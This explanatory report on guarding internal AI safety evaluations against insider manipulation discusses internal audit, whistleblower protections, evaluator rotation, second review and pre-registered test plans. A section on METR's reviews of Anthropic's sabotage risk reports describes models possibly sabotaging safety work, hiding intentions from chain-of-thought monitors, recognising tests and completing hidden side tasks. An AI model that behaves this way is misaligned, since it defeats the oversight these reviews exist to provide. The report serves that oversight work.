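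Schuett's example is OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and reportedly felt he had withheld important information. Altman soon returned, and three of the four directors who voted to dismiss him left the board. Schuett does not claim that internal auditors would have prevented this, and it would be hard to know. But the case shows how badly things can go when directors distrust what executives tell them and have no other source of information.

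Schuett argues that a company might never test for a certain ability, or that its laboratory results might not carry over to the real world. He adds that the people who test a model during training are often the people who built it, and may play down a worrying result without realising it. He suggests that auditors examine how the company chooses its tests, try to predict later results from earlier ones, and sit in on the meetings where staff discuss what the results mean.

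Having an auditor sit in on those meetings seems the most valuable of these ideas. Motivated judgement leaves few traces in a log, but an auditor in the room would hear a team spend an hour explaining away a high score and two minutes accepting a low one. She could also sit in when staff decide whether their safeguards are adequate. Schuett points out that everyone involved has a strong reason to conclude that the safeguards are adequate, because a pause would be so expensive.

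He concedes that auditors would delay releases. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and he thinks auditors would probably have found flaws that could have added weeks or months. But he argues that haste can also be expensive, since Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. The Bard example makes his case look stronger than it is, because investors noticed those mistakes at once, whereas an evaluation that wrongly found no biological weapons risk might cost the company nothing for years.

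When Schuett wrote, none of the leading AI developers had an internal audit function, as far as outsiders could tell. Google DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, employs internal auditors, but they do not necessarily examine tests of AI models.

### How a company could set it up

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) considers options for what auditors examine, who employs them, how often they conduct audits and what they may see.

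Auditors can examine the model, the systems around it or the way the company makes decisions. Checking whether a dangerous-capability test reflects what the model can do is the most direct approach, but it is also the most expensive, and the findings go out of date quickly as people discover new ways of prompting. Checking decision-making is cheaper and its findings last longer, but it can miss what is happening in practice. Gomez and colleagues cite Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had risk registers and incident procedures when hackers broke in in 2017 through a known, unpatched flaw.

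All of these approaches are relevant to insider influence. A review of decision-making could reveal that the head of evaluations gets a bonus for launching on time. An audit of the systems could show that engineers can delete failed runs. Neither would reveal weak elicitation, which someone can detect only by working with the model.

Auditors who are employees know the company best and can review confidential information without taking it outside, but outsiders may doubt that they can judge their own company's work impartially. An outside firm looks more independent and can start sooner, but it may also be selling the company other services, which gives it a reason to please the company. Gomez and colleagues think a mixture offers the best balance, with a chief audit executive inside the company who brings in specialists when needed. A company can also change its approach over time. Monzo,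 a British online bank, began with fully outsourced auditors in 2018 and had moved most of the work in-house by 2024.

Their AI example of a mixed arrangement is METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's answers to a detailed list of assumptions and did not inspect most of the sensitive evidence itself. This kept the secrets safe but left Anthropic's staff in control of the evidence, the main thing an audit for insider influence would need to avoid.

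Gomez and colleagues want in-house auditors to report directly to the board, work separately from both the product and safety teams, and have no incentives tied to a model's development or launch. There should also be a cooling-off period before someone who moves from the safety team into audit can review controls they helped design.

High-risk areas usually get an audit once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out about every 110 days, so a company could release three between annual audits. Even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks, or around half the interval between releases. They therefore suggest yearly audits for decision-making, extra audits after an incident or when a threshold is crossed, and automated checks that run continuously. Someone also has to check the automated tools for tampering, such as Ronald Harris's tampering with laptops in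 Nevada. More frequent audits would also take time from the few people who know how to run the tests.

The conclusions auditors can draw depend on what the company lets them see. Policies and organisation charts show what is supposed to happen, but auditors need interviews and incident records to find out whether it does. Without test logs or access to the model, they cannot vouch for a test result and should say openly that they are offering only limited assurance.

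A company can give evaluators access to its most sensitive material in a secure room or for a limited time. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined the private reasoning of two OpenAI models with limits on how much it could see and for how long. Private interviews may be more useful than technical access for detecting insider influence. Staff at the Hinton laboratory spoke up about Annie Dookhan within days of getting a new director.

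### What the EU Code of Practice requires

European rules already push the largest developers towards something like internal audit. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of the EU's Code of Practice that covers the most advanced models. Companies can choose to sign it as a way of complying with the EU's AI Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have.

Under Commitment 8 of the code, as Gomez and colleagues describe it, a signatory must assign and document responsibility for assessing whether its risk management is adequate, and the results must go to the board or an equivalent body. The company may decide how to organise and staff the work, so it could probably comply with a small team and some outside help.

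Under Measure 8.3, signatories should promote a healthy risk culture. Examples of such a culture include giving staff who assess risks the incentives and enough independence to make unbiased judgements, surveying staff anonymously about whether they feel able to raise concerns, and not retaliating against workers who give authorities information about serious risks. These are close to the parts of independence set out above, but they are only examples, so a company that ties an evaluator's bonus to a launch has not necessarily broken the code.

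### Does the reporting line change what auditors find?

The evidence is mixed on whether auditors are franker when they report to the board instead of to management. *Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk* (Norman, Rose and Rose, 2010) describes an experiment with 172 experienced internal auditors. Those who were to report to the board's audit committee rated the risk of fraud lower than those who were to report to management. They also saw more personal danger in reporting a high risk to the committee.

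One plausible explanation is that telling a manager about a problem is routine, whereas telling the board can amount to accusing the manager. An auditor who still depends on that manager for her budget or next job may want to be very sure before going to the board. The experiment used a hypothetical case, so it cannot show what auditors would have discovered in a real one, but it suggests that having auditors report to the board can backfire if management still controls their pay and careers.

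Evidence from real companies is more encouraging. *Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality* (Abbott, Daugherty, Parker and Peters, 2016) surveyed chief internal auditors at large American companies and compared their answers with the quality of the companies' accounts. Internal audit was associated with better accounts only where the auditors were both competent and independent of management. The study does not prove that independence caused the difference, because well-run companies may both hire better auditors and keep better accounts.

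Formal independence can also weaken. In interviews Mélanie Roussy published in 2013, internal auditors in Quebec's public sector described themselves largely as helpers and protectors of the top manager, although they were also supposed to serve an audit committee. Schuett cites her work when he warns that senior managers often find informal ways to influence their auditors.

Nobody appears to have run a comparable study of AI evaluators. The accounting research supports changing several aspects of independence together, since changing only who evaluators report to may do little.

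### Three objections

The people who trained a model know its quirks and can often get it to perform better than others can. A strictly separate team might therefore wrongly conclude more often that a model is safe. But the company can use the builders' knowledge without letting them judge the result. Builders could supply tools and prompts, and anyone in the company could submit a method that gets a higher score, while the separate team decided when to stop testing, which runs to exclude and how to grade. Schuett mentions that some developers also have a separate team test the finished model with prompts that its builders have not seen.

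The shortage of skilled people is harder to solve. Few candidates understand both AI and auditing, and Abbott and colleagues' result suggests that an independent auditor who doesn't understand the tests would achieve little. Schuett recommends training some auditors in AI and some AI specialists in auditing. That could work for test software and statistics within a year or two, but it would not produce another expert on dangerous pathogens. If a company has only one such expert, giving her a different manager would not make her work independent.

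Evaluators who own company shares have a conflict of interest, whoever they report to. Suppose an evaluator owns $2 million of her employer's shares and a delayed launch would reduce their value by 5%. She would lose $100,000, as would an internal auditor with the same holding. Shares also give staff a reason to avoid disasters, but a weaker one. If the launch carried a 1% chance of a disaster that made the shares worthless, her expected loss from going ahead, which excludes the harm to everyone else, would be $20,000, a fifth of what the delay would cost her.

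The company could pay evaluators and auditors in cash, or have them sell their shares on a fixed schedule. This would be expensive at a company whose value is rising fast, and some good evaluators might move to teams that still receive shares. A cheaper measure would be to tell the board how much each senior evaluator stands to gain. The members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company, which shows that some qualified people will accept those terms, at least for oversight.

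### Reporting manipulation inside the company

Independence will sometimes fail, so a tester who sees a colleague delete inconvenient runs needs a way to report it. Under OpenAI's published Raising Concerns Policy, any employee can raise concerns about violations of the Preparedness Framework or about how the company applies it. The company promises to track and investigate these reports. The framework's promise mentions only employees, although contractors often do safety testing.

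Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since rewritten, staff could anonymously report noncompliance to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic promised to protect them from retaliation and to have a way to pass complaints about the officer to board members. This separate route was important because the officer helped make the decisions that staff might complain about.

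Channels for reporting violations work best for deliberate falsification. A tester who thinks her team stopped elicitation too early may not be able to cite a broken rule, because the safety frameworks leave the amount of effort largely to judgement. OpenAI's wording is somewhat broader because it covers complaints about how the company applies its framework, which could include weak testing.

Schuett suggests internal audit as a contact point for whistleblowers. Auditors do not answer to the managers involved, and the information would stay inside the company, which matters if it concerns weapons. This is not a usual role for auditors, and it would work only if staff believed the auditors were independent.

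### Legal protection in California and elsewhere

California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI signed in September 2025, expanded the state's whistleblower protections. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, every employee is protected from retaliation for reporting a violation of the law to the authorities or a superior. Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents are also protected when they report a catastrophic danger, even if nobody has broken a law. It is unclear exactly who belongs to this group, but evaluators of dangerous capabilities almost certainly do.

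Contractors do not have this protection, although AI companies often use them for red-teaming. Lawmakers removed contractors from the bill, according to a California Assembly analysis. Outside evaluators have no protection either.

How much the law helps depends on the form of insider influence. If staff delete runs and the company then publishes a safety report it knows to be false, it has probably broken SB 53, which forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks. A tester could report this to California's attorney general. But the law exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith, so a team that sincerely believed it had tried hard enough may have broken no law. The law also requires a company to follow its own published safety framework, but this rule is much less useful when the framework calls for "holistic judgment" than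 when it sets a definite procedure.

A tester could instead report a catastrophic danger, but she would need reasonable cause to believe that it was specific and substantial. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a single incident of certain kinds will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A tester who believes that a biology test was too weak to show whether a model is dangerous would struggle to meet that standard, because her complaint is that the evidence is missing.

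SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and share reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. The sharing requirement does not apply to an officer or director accused of wrongdoing in a report, as Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* explains. The channel gives evaluators a route to the board, which OpenAI's framework does not give its own advisory group.

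An employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but the law protects her from retaliation only if she also has reasonable cause for that belief. If the company worked out which employee had sent a sincere but poorly supported report, she might have no claim under this law.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. The state can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53. An employee can also sue for damages, and the law shifts part of the burden of proof to the employer. This is probably a stronger deterrent than the fine. But even a successful complaint may not get the evaluation corrected. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken a law.

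The law might not protect staff who share concerns with an outside evaluator, because it mainly covers reports to public authorities, superiors and colleagues with the power to investigate. Two of the researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 say they had shared concerns with an outside evaluator, with the company's permission. New York's general whistleblower law is broader in other respects. It protects contractors as well as employees, and it covers reports of a substantial danger to public health or safety without California's threshold of 50 victims.

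In the EU, the whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It covers contractors, former staff and relatives who might suffer retaliation. But the experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter thought existing protections had gaps, and called for a dedicated channel at the EU's AI Office, which opened one in November 2025. Staff in Europe can use it to report breaches of the Act. A tester in San Francisco could use it too, but if her employer fired her for it, she would probably have to rely on Californian law.

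## Does rotating the evaluators help?

Whistleblower protection is useful only if somebody notices a distorted test and is willing to report it. Rotation, the planned replacement of people in evaluating or reviewing posts, is a way to make it more likely that somebody will notice.

People need time to build enough trust to distort a result together. An evaluator who has worked with the same launch team for four years may accept a weak test because the team once did her a favour, or because she will need one next month. Her successor doesn't owe the team any favours yet, and will also read the old files and may ask why the testers dropped six tasks from last spring's hacking test after the model solved them.

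Concealment often takes constant attention, too. Jérôme Kerviel, the trader whose hidden bets cost the French bank Société Générale €4.9 billion in 2008, had taken only four days' holiday the year before. American bank regulators have long recommended that staff in sensitive jobs take two consecutive weeks off each year, so that a colleague has to do their work.

Rotation does much less to reduce pressure from senior management. A chief executive who wants the report by Friday will also want it by Friday from a new evaluator, who will probably have a similar financial interest in the launch. When OpenAI advertised for a new head of Preparedness, it offered $550,000 a year plus equity, according to Mint's *'Things to move fast'*. Replacing the person in such a job every year would not remove the conflict of interest.

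### Bribes in a laboratory and bad news at a bank

Klaus Abbink tested whether rotation breaks up corrupt relationships in *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy* (2004). Participants played a bribery game for 30 rounds, some as firms and others as officials. A firm could offer an official money. The official accepted or refused it, then chose between a neutral decision and one that helped the firm at other people's expense. Abbink paired firms and officials at random in every round. Compared with an earlier experiment in which the same pairs played together throughout, the average bribe fell by almost half and harmful decisions fell by about two thirds.

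This is probably because officials who have already taken the money gain nothing by returning the favour to a firm they won't deal with again, and the firm, knowing this, has less reason to pay. When the two expect to meet again, each can reward the other for keeping the bargain.

The result is encouraging, but the game left out most of what makes rotation difficult. The officials needed no expertise, so none was lost when they moved. Nobody inherited a predecessor's files, so the experiment didn't test whether a successor would spot past distortion. Every firm also kept meeting new officials, whereas an evaluator at an AI company would still answer to the same executives after each rotation.

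A study of a bank in Argentina offers a closer parallel to internal safety evaluations. *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (2010), by Andrew Hertzberg, José Liberti and Daniel Paravisini, examined loan officers who reported to their own employer on whether companies were likely to repay. The bank routinely moved officers to new borrowers, usually after about three years. When officers expected to move soon, their reports became more accurate and contained more bad news.

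Hertzberg and colleagues attribute this to the officers' concern for their careers. Admitting that a borrower is in trouble makes an officer look bad, but having a successor discover and report the problem looks worse. The officers therefore became more candid before they were replaced. A safety tester might also become more candid and rerun a doubtful test in her last months in the job.

But the loan officers knew that a borrower's true condition would probably become known, since a company that can't repay its loan eventually misses a payment. An evaluator who wrongly concludes that a model poses no biological danger may never be proved wrong. Rotation should therefore work better for hacking tests, which a successor can rerun, than for judgements about what a novice could do in a laboratory with a model's help.

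### Audit partners and audit firms

Accounting has the most evidence on rotation, because many countries require companies to change their auditors. Some rules require a change of the partner in charge of the audit, while others require a change of the whole audit firm.

The best evidence for rotating audit partners comes from China, where a partner had to step down after five years. *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (2014), by Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang, found that auditors made more corrections to companies' draft accounts in the departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. The increase in the last year resembles the behaviour of the Argentine loan officers, and the increase in the first year is what one would expect from someone new to the accounts.

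American results are less favourable. In *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure* (2021), Brandon Gipper, Luzi Hail and Christian Leuz used regulators' data on many listed companies. On average, they found no decline in audit quality the longer a partner stayed with a client, and little sign of improvement when a new partner took over. In 2014, Barri Litt and colleagues found that companies' financial reports were of lower quality in the first two years under a new partner than in the last two under the old one.

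Rotation could still be useful despite the null result. American partners already had to rotate off after five years, so all of them knew a successor would see their work. If that knowledge kept them careful from the start, quality would stay level over the five years, as Gipper and colleagues found. Audit firms also appear to have planned the handovers carefully, which would hide some of rotation's drawbacks.

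Changing the whole audit firm is more disruptive. Italy has required it since the 1970s, with a limit of nine years for listed companies. Mara Cameran and colleagues, in *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (2015), found that new firms spent about 17% more hours than normal on the first year's audit. Even so, the quality of the audited earnings was lower in the first three years than later.

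A second Italian study is more relevant to AI companies because it concerns reappointment. An audit firm's nine years were divided into three-year terms, and the client could decline to renew after the first or second. In *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality* (2016), Cameran, Annalisa Prencipe and Marco Trombetta found that auditors were stricter in the third term, when they could no longer be reappointed. The researchers measured strictness by how far companies' accounts relied on unusual accruals, the non-cash entries that managers can use to make profits look better.

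The auditors may have become stricter because they no longer had to please the client, or because they knew the client better by the seventh year, which would fit the first Italian study equally well. An experiment by Nicholas Dopuch, Ronald King and Rachel Schwartz (2001) gives some support to the incentive explanation. Participants who played auditors were less willing to issue reports biased in management's favour when they had to rotate.

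### Inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, where they work alongside the operator's staff every day. To keep them objective, it has limited their time at one site to seven years, up from five. The commission pays the inspectors, so they depend much less on the plant's goodwill than Boeing's certifying engineers did on Boeing's.

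There appears to be no good test of whether the limit makes inspections stricter. The limit doesn't guarantee that inspectors will act on what they see. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a large cavity into the reactor's lid. A review by the commission found that its inspectors had known of some warning signs and had not followed them up.

A seven-year term is a compromise between limiting familiarity and keeping knowledge of a complicated plant, and it suits plants because they change slowly. At an AI company, someone finishing a seven-year term in 2026 would have started when OpenAI's newest language model was GPT-2, which struggled to write a coherent page. Much of what an evaluator knows about a particular model goes out of date within months, so a company loses less by keeping terms short. Skill at elicitation and knowledge of pathogens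 stay useful longer and are harder to replace.

### Replacing one person at a time

A company can reduce the loss by staggering the changes. Suppose three evaluators cover biological risks and each serves 18 months. The company could replace one every six months instead of all three at once. To start the cycle, it would give the first three evaluators terms of six, 12 and 18 months.

| | One replaced every six months | All three replaced every 18 months |
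|---|---|---|
| New evaluators needed in 18 months | 3 | 3 |
| Average time in the post over the cycle | 9 months | 9 months |
| Time in the post just after a change | 0, 6 and 12 months | 0, 0 and 0 months |
| Longest time any two people work together | 12 months | 18 months |
| Wait between newcomers | 6 months | 18 months |

The two schemes need the same number of people and give them the same average experience. But if a new evaluator takes three months to learn the job, the staggered team always has at least two people who know it, while the other team has none for the first three months. This gap is dangerous at a company that releases a major model about every 110 days, because there is a 91/110, or 83%, chance of a release in those 91 days.

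Staggering also exposes distortion sooner. Suppose an evaluator begins leaving out inconvenient runs on her first day. New colleagues arrive after six and 12 months, and her successor arrives after 18. If each newcomer has an independent 30% chance of noticing and reporting the problem, the chance that at least one has reported it is 30% after the first arrives, 51% after the second and about 66% (1 − 0.7³) after the third. If all three evaluators leave together, their successors also have a 66% chance between them, but they arrive only after the company has released about five models, and nobody who could explain the old results is still on the team.

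The weak point in this calculation is its assumption of independence. The two who stay will train the newcomer, and they may teach her that the team always reviews solved tasks for faults and seldom reviews the failures. In *The perpetuation of an arbitrary tradition* (1961), Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell studied how such habits spread. They showed small groups a stationary point of light in a dark room, where it seems to move, and asked how far it had moved. Accomplices in each group gave greatly exaggerated answers. The experimenters then replaced the members one at a time. After the last accomplice had left, the newcomers' estimates stayed inflated for about four or five more replacements.

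An evaluation team might lose a bad habit faster, because its members can check their work against firmer evidence than an optical illusion, but it might keep the habit longer if it suits the company. Replacing everyone at once would stop old members from passing the habit to new ones, but it would have serious drawbacks. A less drastic remedy is to have each newcomer rerun an old test from the written instructions before her colleagues show her how they do it, and write down whatever surprised her.

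Even staggered rotation requires many experts. Over six years, 15 people would hold the three posts in the example, compared with three if nobody left. Few companies could find 15 suitable specialists in dangerous pathogens, and all 15 would learn sensitive details about how to build weapons, which is itself a security risk. For biology, it may be wiser to keep the specialists and rotate the people who maintain the test software, decide which runs to exclude and write the report.

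Rotation can also bias evaluators toward the teams they expect to join next. Someone who expects to move to a product team in the spring has a reason not to delay its launch this winter. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) found that credit-rating analysts who later went to work for a company they rated had tended to inflate its ratings before they moved. An AI company could guarantee departing evaluators a comparable post and keep them out of any team whose model they had recently judged.

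### OpenAI's one-year terms

OpenAI's April 2025 framework has a rotation rule for the Safety Advisory Group but none for the staff who produce the test results. The group's members serve one-year terms, which leadership may renew. OpenAI says renewal is allowed for continuity of knowledge, and that it also wants "fresh and timely perspectives" in the group. The chair's role is "expected to rotate", but the framework sets no date or maximum term.

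This rule sets no limit on reappointments, so the same people could serve for a decade and become as close to the launch teams as any permanent staff. Every member also needs leadership's approval each year to stay. The Italian auditors likewise depended on reappointment for their first six years, and they became stricter only when they were no longer eligible for another term.

An executive could weaken the group this way without planning to, and without any single decision looking like a purge. Suppose half of the members are willing to challenge a weak report. Each year the executive reappoints all the members who aren't willing, but only half of those who are, perhaps because the others seemed difficult to work with. If half of the replacements are also willing to challenge, the share of challengers falls by a quarter every year, from 50% to about 38% after one year, 28% after two and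 21% after three.

The rule for the chair has a similar drawback. Because it sets no date for replacing the chair, leadership could do so shortly before a difficult decision, or leave an agreeable chair in place. The framework also doesn't say that members' terms should end at different times. If they all end together, leadership could replace the whole group at once, and the company would lose the members who knew how the group had judged earlier models.

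There is a case for OpenAI's arrangement. A one-year term gives members time to assess a few major models, and a member who stops paying attention can soon be replaced. Busy senior staff may be more willing to accept a short commitment, and an executive who wants hard questions can use the annual appointments to bring in sceptics. But this case depends on the executive wanting to be challenged, and a safeguard against insider influence should work even when the executive doesn't.

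On balance, the present rule probably weakens independence. A non-renewable three-year term would be better. A third of the members would leave each year, and the board's safety committee would approve their successors. Members would have time to learn the work and no reason to try to win another term. The Comptroller General, who heads the US government's audit office, serves a single 15-year term on the same principle.

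It is unclear how long OpenAI's rule will last. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 leaves the 2025 terms of office in place. In announcing it, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) promised to revise the Preparedness Framework. It described new monitoring, alignment and security work in some detail but did not mention the advisory group. The group still existed in November, when OpenAI described its current reviews, and the company does not appear to have announced any change to the terms.

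The terms of office are set out in the Preparedness Framework, and little prevents leadership from changing them. The advisory group reviews proposed amendments to that document, but leadership makes the final decision. Material changes to a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, must go before the board's safety committee, and OpenAI promises to publish those changes with reasons within 30 days. That promise may not cover changes to the terms of office.

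### Rotation and turnover at AI companies

No other leading AI company appears to have published a rule that rotates the people who run or judge its tests for dangerous capabilities. The closest parallel is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members also served one-year terms when Anthropic described it in 2023. But the trustees elected their own successors, so a trustee who annoyed the chief executive did not need his approval to stay. The two companies chose the same term length but opposite rules for who decides on renewal, and the renewal rule matters more.

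Companies often change their evaluators, but not according to a plan. Mint reports that after OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry out of its Preparedness team, other researchers soon left the team too. A later head, Dylan Scandinaro, arrived in February 2026 after nine months at Anthropic and nearly three years at Google DeepMind. The team's disputed reorganisation followed within six months.

Someone who has worked at two rival companies may well notice weaknesses that long-serving staff have stopped seeing, so even unplanned turnover can bring some of the benefit of rotation. But people who leave suddenly can't train a successor, and nobody is obliged to review their work. They also lack the Argentine loan officers' reason to correct a doubtful report before leaving, because they didn't know that someone else would soon read it.

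## Do second reviewers and tamper-evident records help?

Rotation brings a new person to a test months later. A company can also have a second person check a result before anyone acts on it, and keep records that the first person can't change without being detected.

A second reviewer helps less when the same pressure can silence both reviewers. Suppose each reviewer misses a distorted result 20% of the time. Two reviewers working independently would both miss it only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). But if something silences every reviewer at once in 10% of cases, such as a launch date that nobody dares to delay, the chance that the distortion gets past n reviewers is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2ⁿ.

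| Reviewers | Chance that all miss it, if independent | Chance with a shared pressure in 10% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 28% |
| 2 | 4% | 13.6% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.7% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 10.1% |

Adding reviewers can't bring the last column below 10%, so after adding a second reviewer the company should focus on reducing the pressure. If the pressure were present in only 5% of cases, two reviewers would both miss 8.8% of distortions. Replacing one of the two with an outsider who isn't subject to the pressure would help even more. The insider would still miss 28% of distortions and the outsider 20%, but only 5.6% would get past both.

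These rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Shared blind spots have the same effect as shared pressure, because two reviewers who read the same summary will both miss whatever it leaves out.

### Why a reviewer may side with the people under review

In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985), the working paper behind a well-known 1986 article, the economist Jean Tirole explained how this kind of silence can arise even when nobody gives an order. He describes an organisation with three levels. An agent does the work, a supervisor observes it and reports on it, and a principal at the top relies on the report. At an AI company, these could be the test team, the reviewer and the board.

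In Tirole's example, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty, and a supervisor inspects a sample. If the principal can see everything the worker and supervisor give each other, he can easily get honest reports. He pays the worker according to the report and pays the supervisor a fixed salary, so the supervisor gains nothing by lying.

This arrangement fails once the worker can secretly reward the supervisor. The worker gains from a good report, the supervisor loses nothing by writing one, and they can share the gain. In the simplest version of the model, the reports become worthless and the principal would do better not to hire a supervisor.

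The reward can be something other than money, such as a favour between colleagues or just the chance to avoid an unpleasant argument. Tirole cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in French state organisations usually sided with their workers when their superiors wanted information.

Tirole concludes that long relationships make collusion easier, which supports rotating the reviewers of safety tests. He also concludes that organisations protect themselves with impersonal rules, because a supervisor with less discretion has less to offer someone who wants to collude. Fixing the grading rules before a safety test limits a reviewer's discretion in the same way.

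Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, add a case in which the agent rewards the supervisor for not looking. This kind of collusion could be harder to prove at an AI company, since a reviewer who read only the summary has concealed nothing. A record of which files she opened would at least show how much she had checked.

### Bribery experiments with two officials

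Many organisations require two people to approve a decision, a rule known as the four-eyes principle. Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested it on 192 participants in a bribery game much like Abbink's, except that the same players stayed together for all ten rounds. A briber could send an official up to 12 units of money, which the experimenter tripled. Favouring the briber in return cost the official 4 units, gave the briber 16 and took 24 from the public, represented by other participants or a medical charity.

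In half of the sessions, two officials had to decide together. Each first chose alone. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute. If they hadn't agreed by then, the honest option won by default, so either official could veto a corrupt deal.

When one official decided, 25% of possible deals succeeded. With two officials, 47% succeeded when each received the full bribe, and 42% when they split it. If the two had decided independently, the rate should have been about 6% (0.25²), or somewhat more, since a large bribe tempts both.

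Schikora's explanation is that pairs were better at working out what was profitable. An official who keeps a bribe and gives nothing back profits once but discourages further bribes. Pairs reciprocated large bribes more often than single officials did, and in their messages, arguments about profit tended to displace concern for the public.

Other experiments have had mixed results. Bühren, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment*, compared participants in China and Germany and also found more corruption when groups decided, among both bribers and the people they bribed. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, put the second person on the briber's side. This made no difference when the game was played once but reduced bribes when it was repeated.

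Safety reviewers spend much of their time looking for honest mistakes. A second reviewer probably helps find them, but these games do not include such mistakes. Schikora's officials also both profited from the deal and faced no risk of punishment. The results are mainly a warning against letting two people who both gain from a launch settle their disagreements in private. A company could reduce that danger by requiring each reviewer to file a written verdict before they talk and sending both verdicts to the board's committee.

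### Two reviews of Anthropic's sabotage reports

Some of the most detailed public examples of second review are reviews of Anthropic's sabotage risk reports. The reports assess whether a model might act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, for example by spoiling safety research. In 2025 Anthropic had its internal Alignment Stress-Testing team and METR review the first report, on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

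The internal team could read the passages Anthropic removed from the public version, but its members worked for the company whose claims they were judging. Anthropic published both reviews. Its report team largely agreed with them but did not endorse every concern, and it chose to publish without waiting to settle the differences.

METR also saw the unredacted report, the internal team's draft review and samples of test data, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR asked the company to let employees read its answers to METR's list of assumptions, which was clever because an employee who knew an answer was wrong could then object.

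Anthropic first said that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure can teach a model to keep bad intentions out of the reasoning that monitors read. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible and revised parts of the report. The first answer may have been an honest mistake, but Anthropic corrected it only after an outsider asked about it.

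METR's list of significant issues shrank from six to three during the review, and its list of minor ones from 17 to nine. METR was less able to test whether Anthropic was telling the truth. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but had interviewed only one by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies in that interview. It also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into the newer model.

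The next review, of the report on Claude Opus 4.6, found something closer to insider influence. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of its own staff to judge whether the model could do a junior researcher's job. It reported that none of the 16 respondents thought the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) points out that three had originally called this likely and two said it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up.

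METR thought the follow-up might have put pressure on the five, but was very unsure how much. The five may have misread the question. But if nobody asked the other 11 whether they had misread it, the correction could only make the model look less capable, as when testers look for faults only in the tasks a model has solved. METR classed the wording as a minor issue. Its larger objection was that a survey of 16 employees would not reliably detect a dangerous new ability, even if they all answered honestly.

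The other main dispute was about evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic had looked for bad behaviour in artificial scenarios. METR expected the model to recognise many of these as tests, and wanted Anthropic to measure how often it did and whether this changed the model's behaviour.

Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions and revised its report, after which METR dropped two significant and six minor issues. In one private answer, Anthropic told METR that an experiment on completing hidden side tasks had methodological problems, and that the model would probably do worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried about undetected errors in the other experiments.

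In the end METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It said it was more confident in this because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. The review improved the report but came too late to affect the launch. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but did not use it, and METR says it rephrased only one minor point to protect confidential information.

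METR was harsher that spring about another Anthropic document, the February Risk Report. METR thought the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR (2026) published two versions of the review, one of the original text and one that anticipated Anthropic's changes, with an appendix on the differences, so readers can see which criticisms the company acted on.

Such a review still depends on someone asking for it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August 2026 Risk Report but had not, according to Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

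### Fixing the rules before the test

A reviewer can do more if the company has made it hard to change a test unnoticed. The simplest way is to write down the plan before anyone sees a score. The plan would specify the exact copy of the model, the tasks, the number of attempts, the time limits, the rules for excluding and grading runs, and the threshold. It would set a minimum effort for elicitation but no maximum, so that testers could still use better ideas.

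The team then runs the plan through a hash function, a program that turns any file into a short fingerprint. Changing even one character produces a different fingerprint. If the board's committee holds the fingerprint, the team can keep the plan secret and still prove later that the plan has not changed. When something unforeseen happens, such as a model cheating, the team can depart from the plan as long as it records why and reports the results under both the original and the changed plan.

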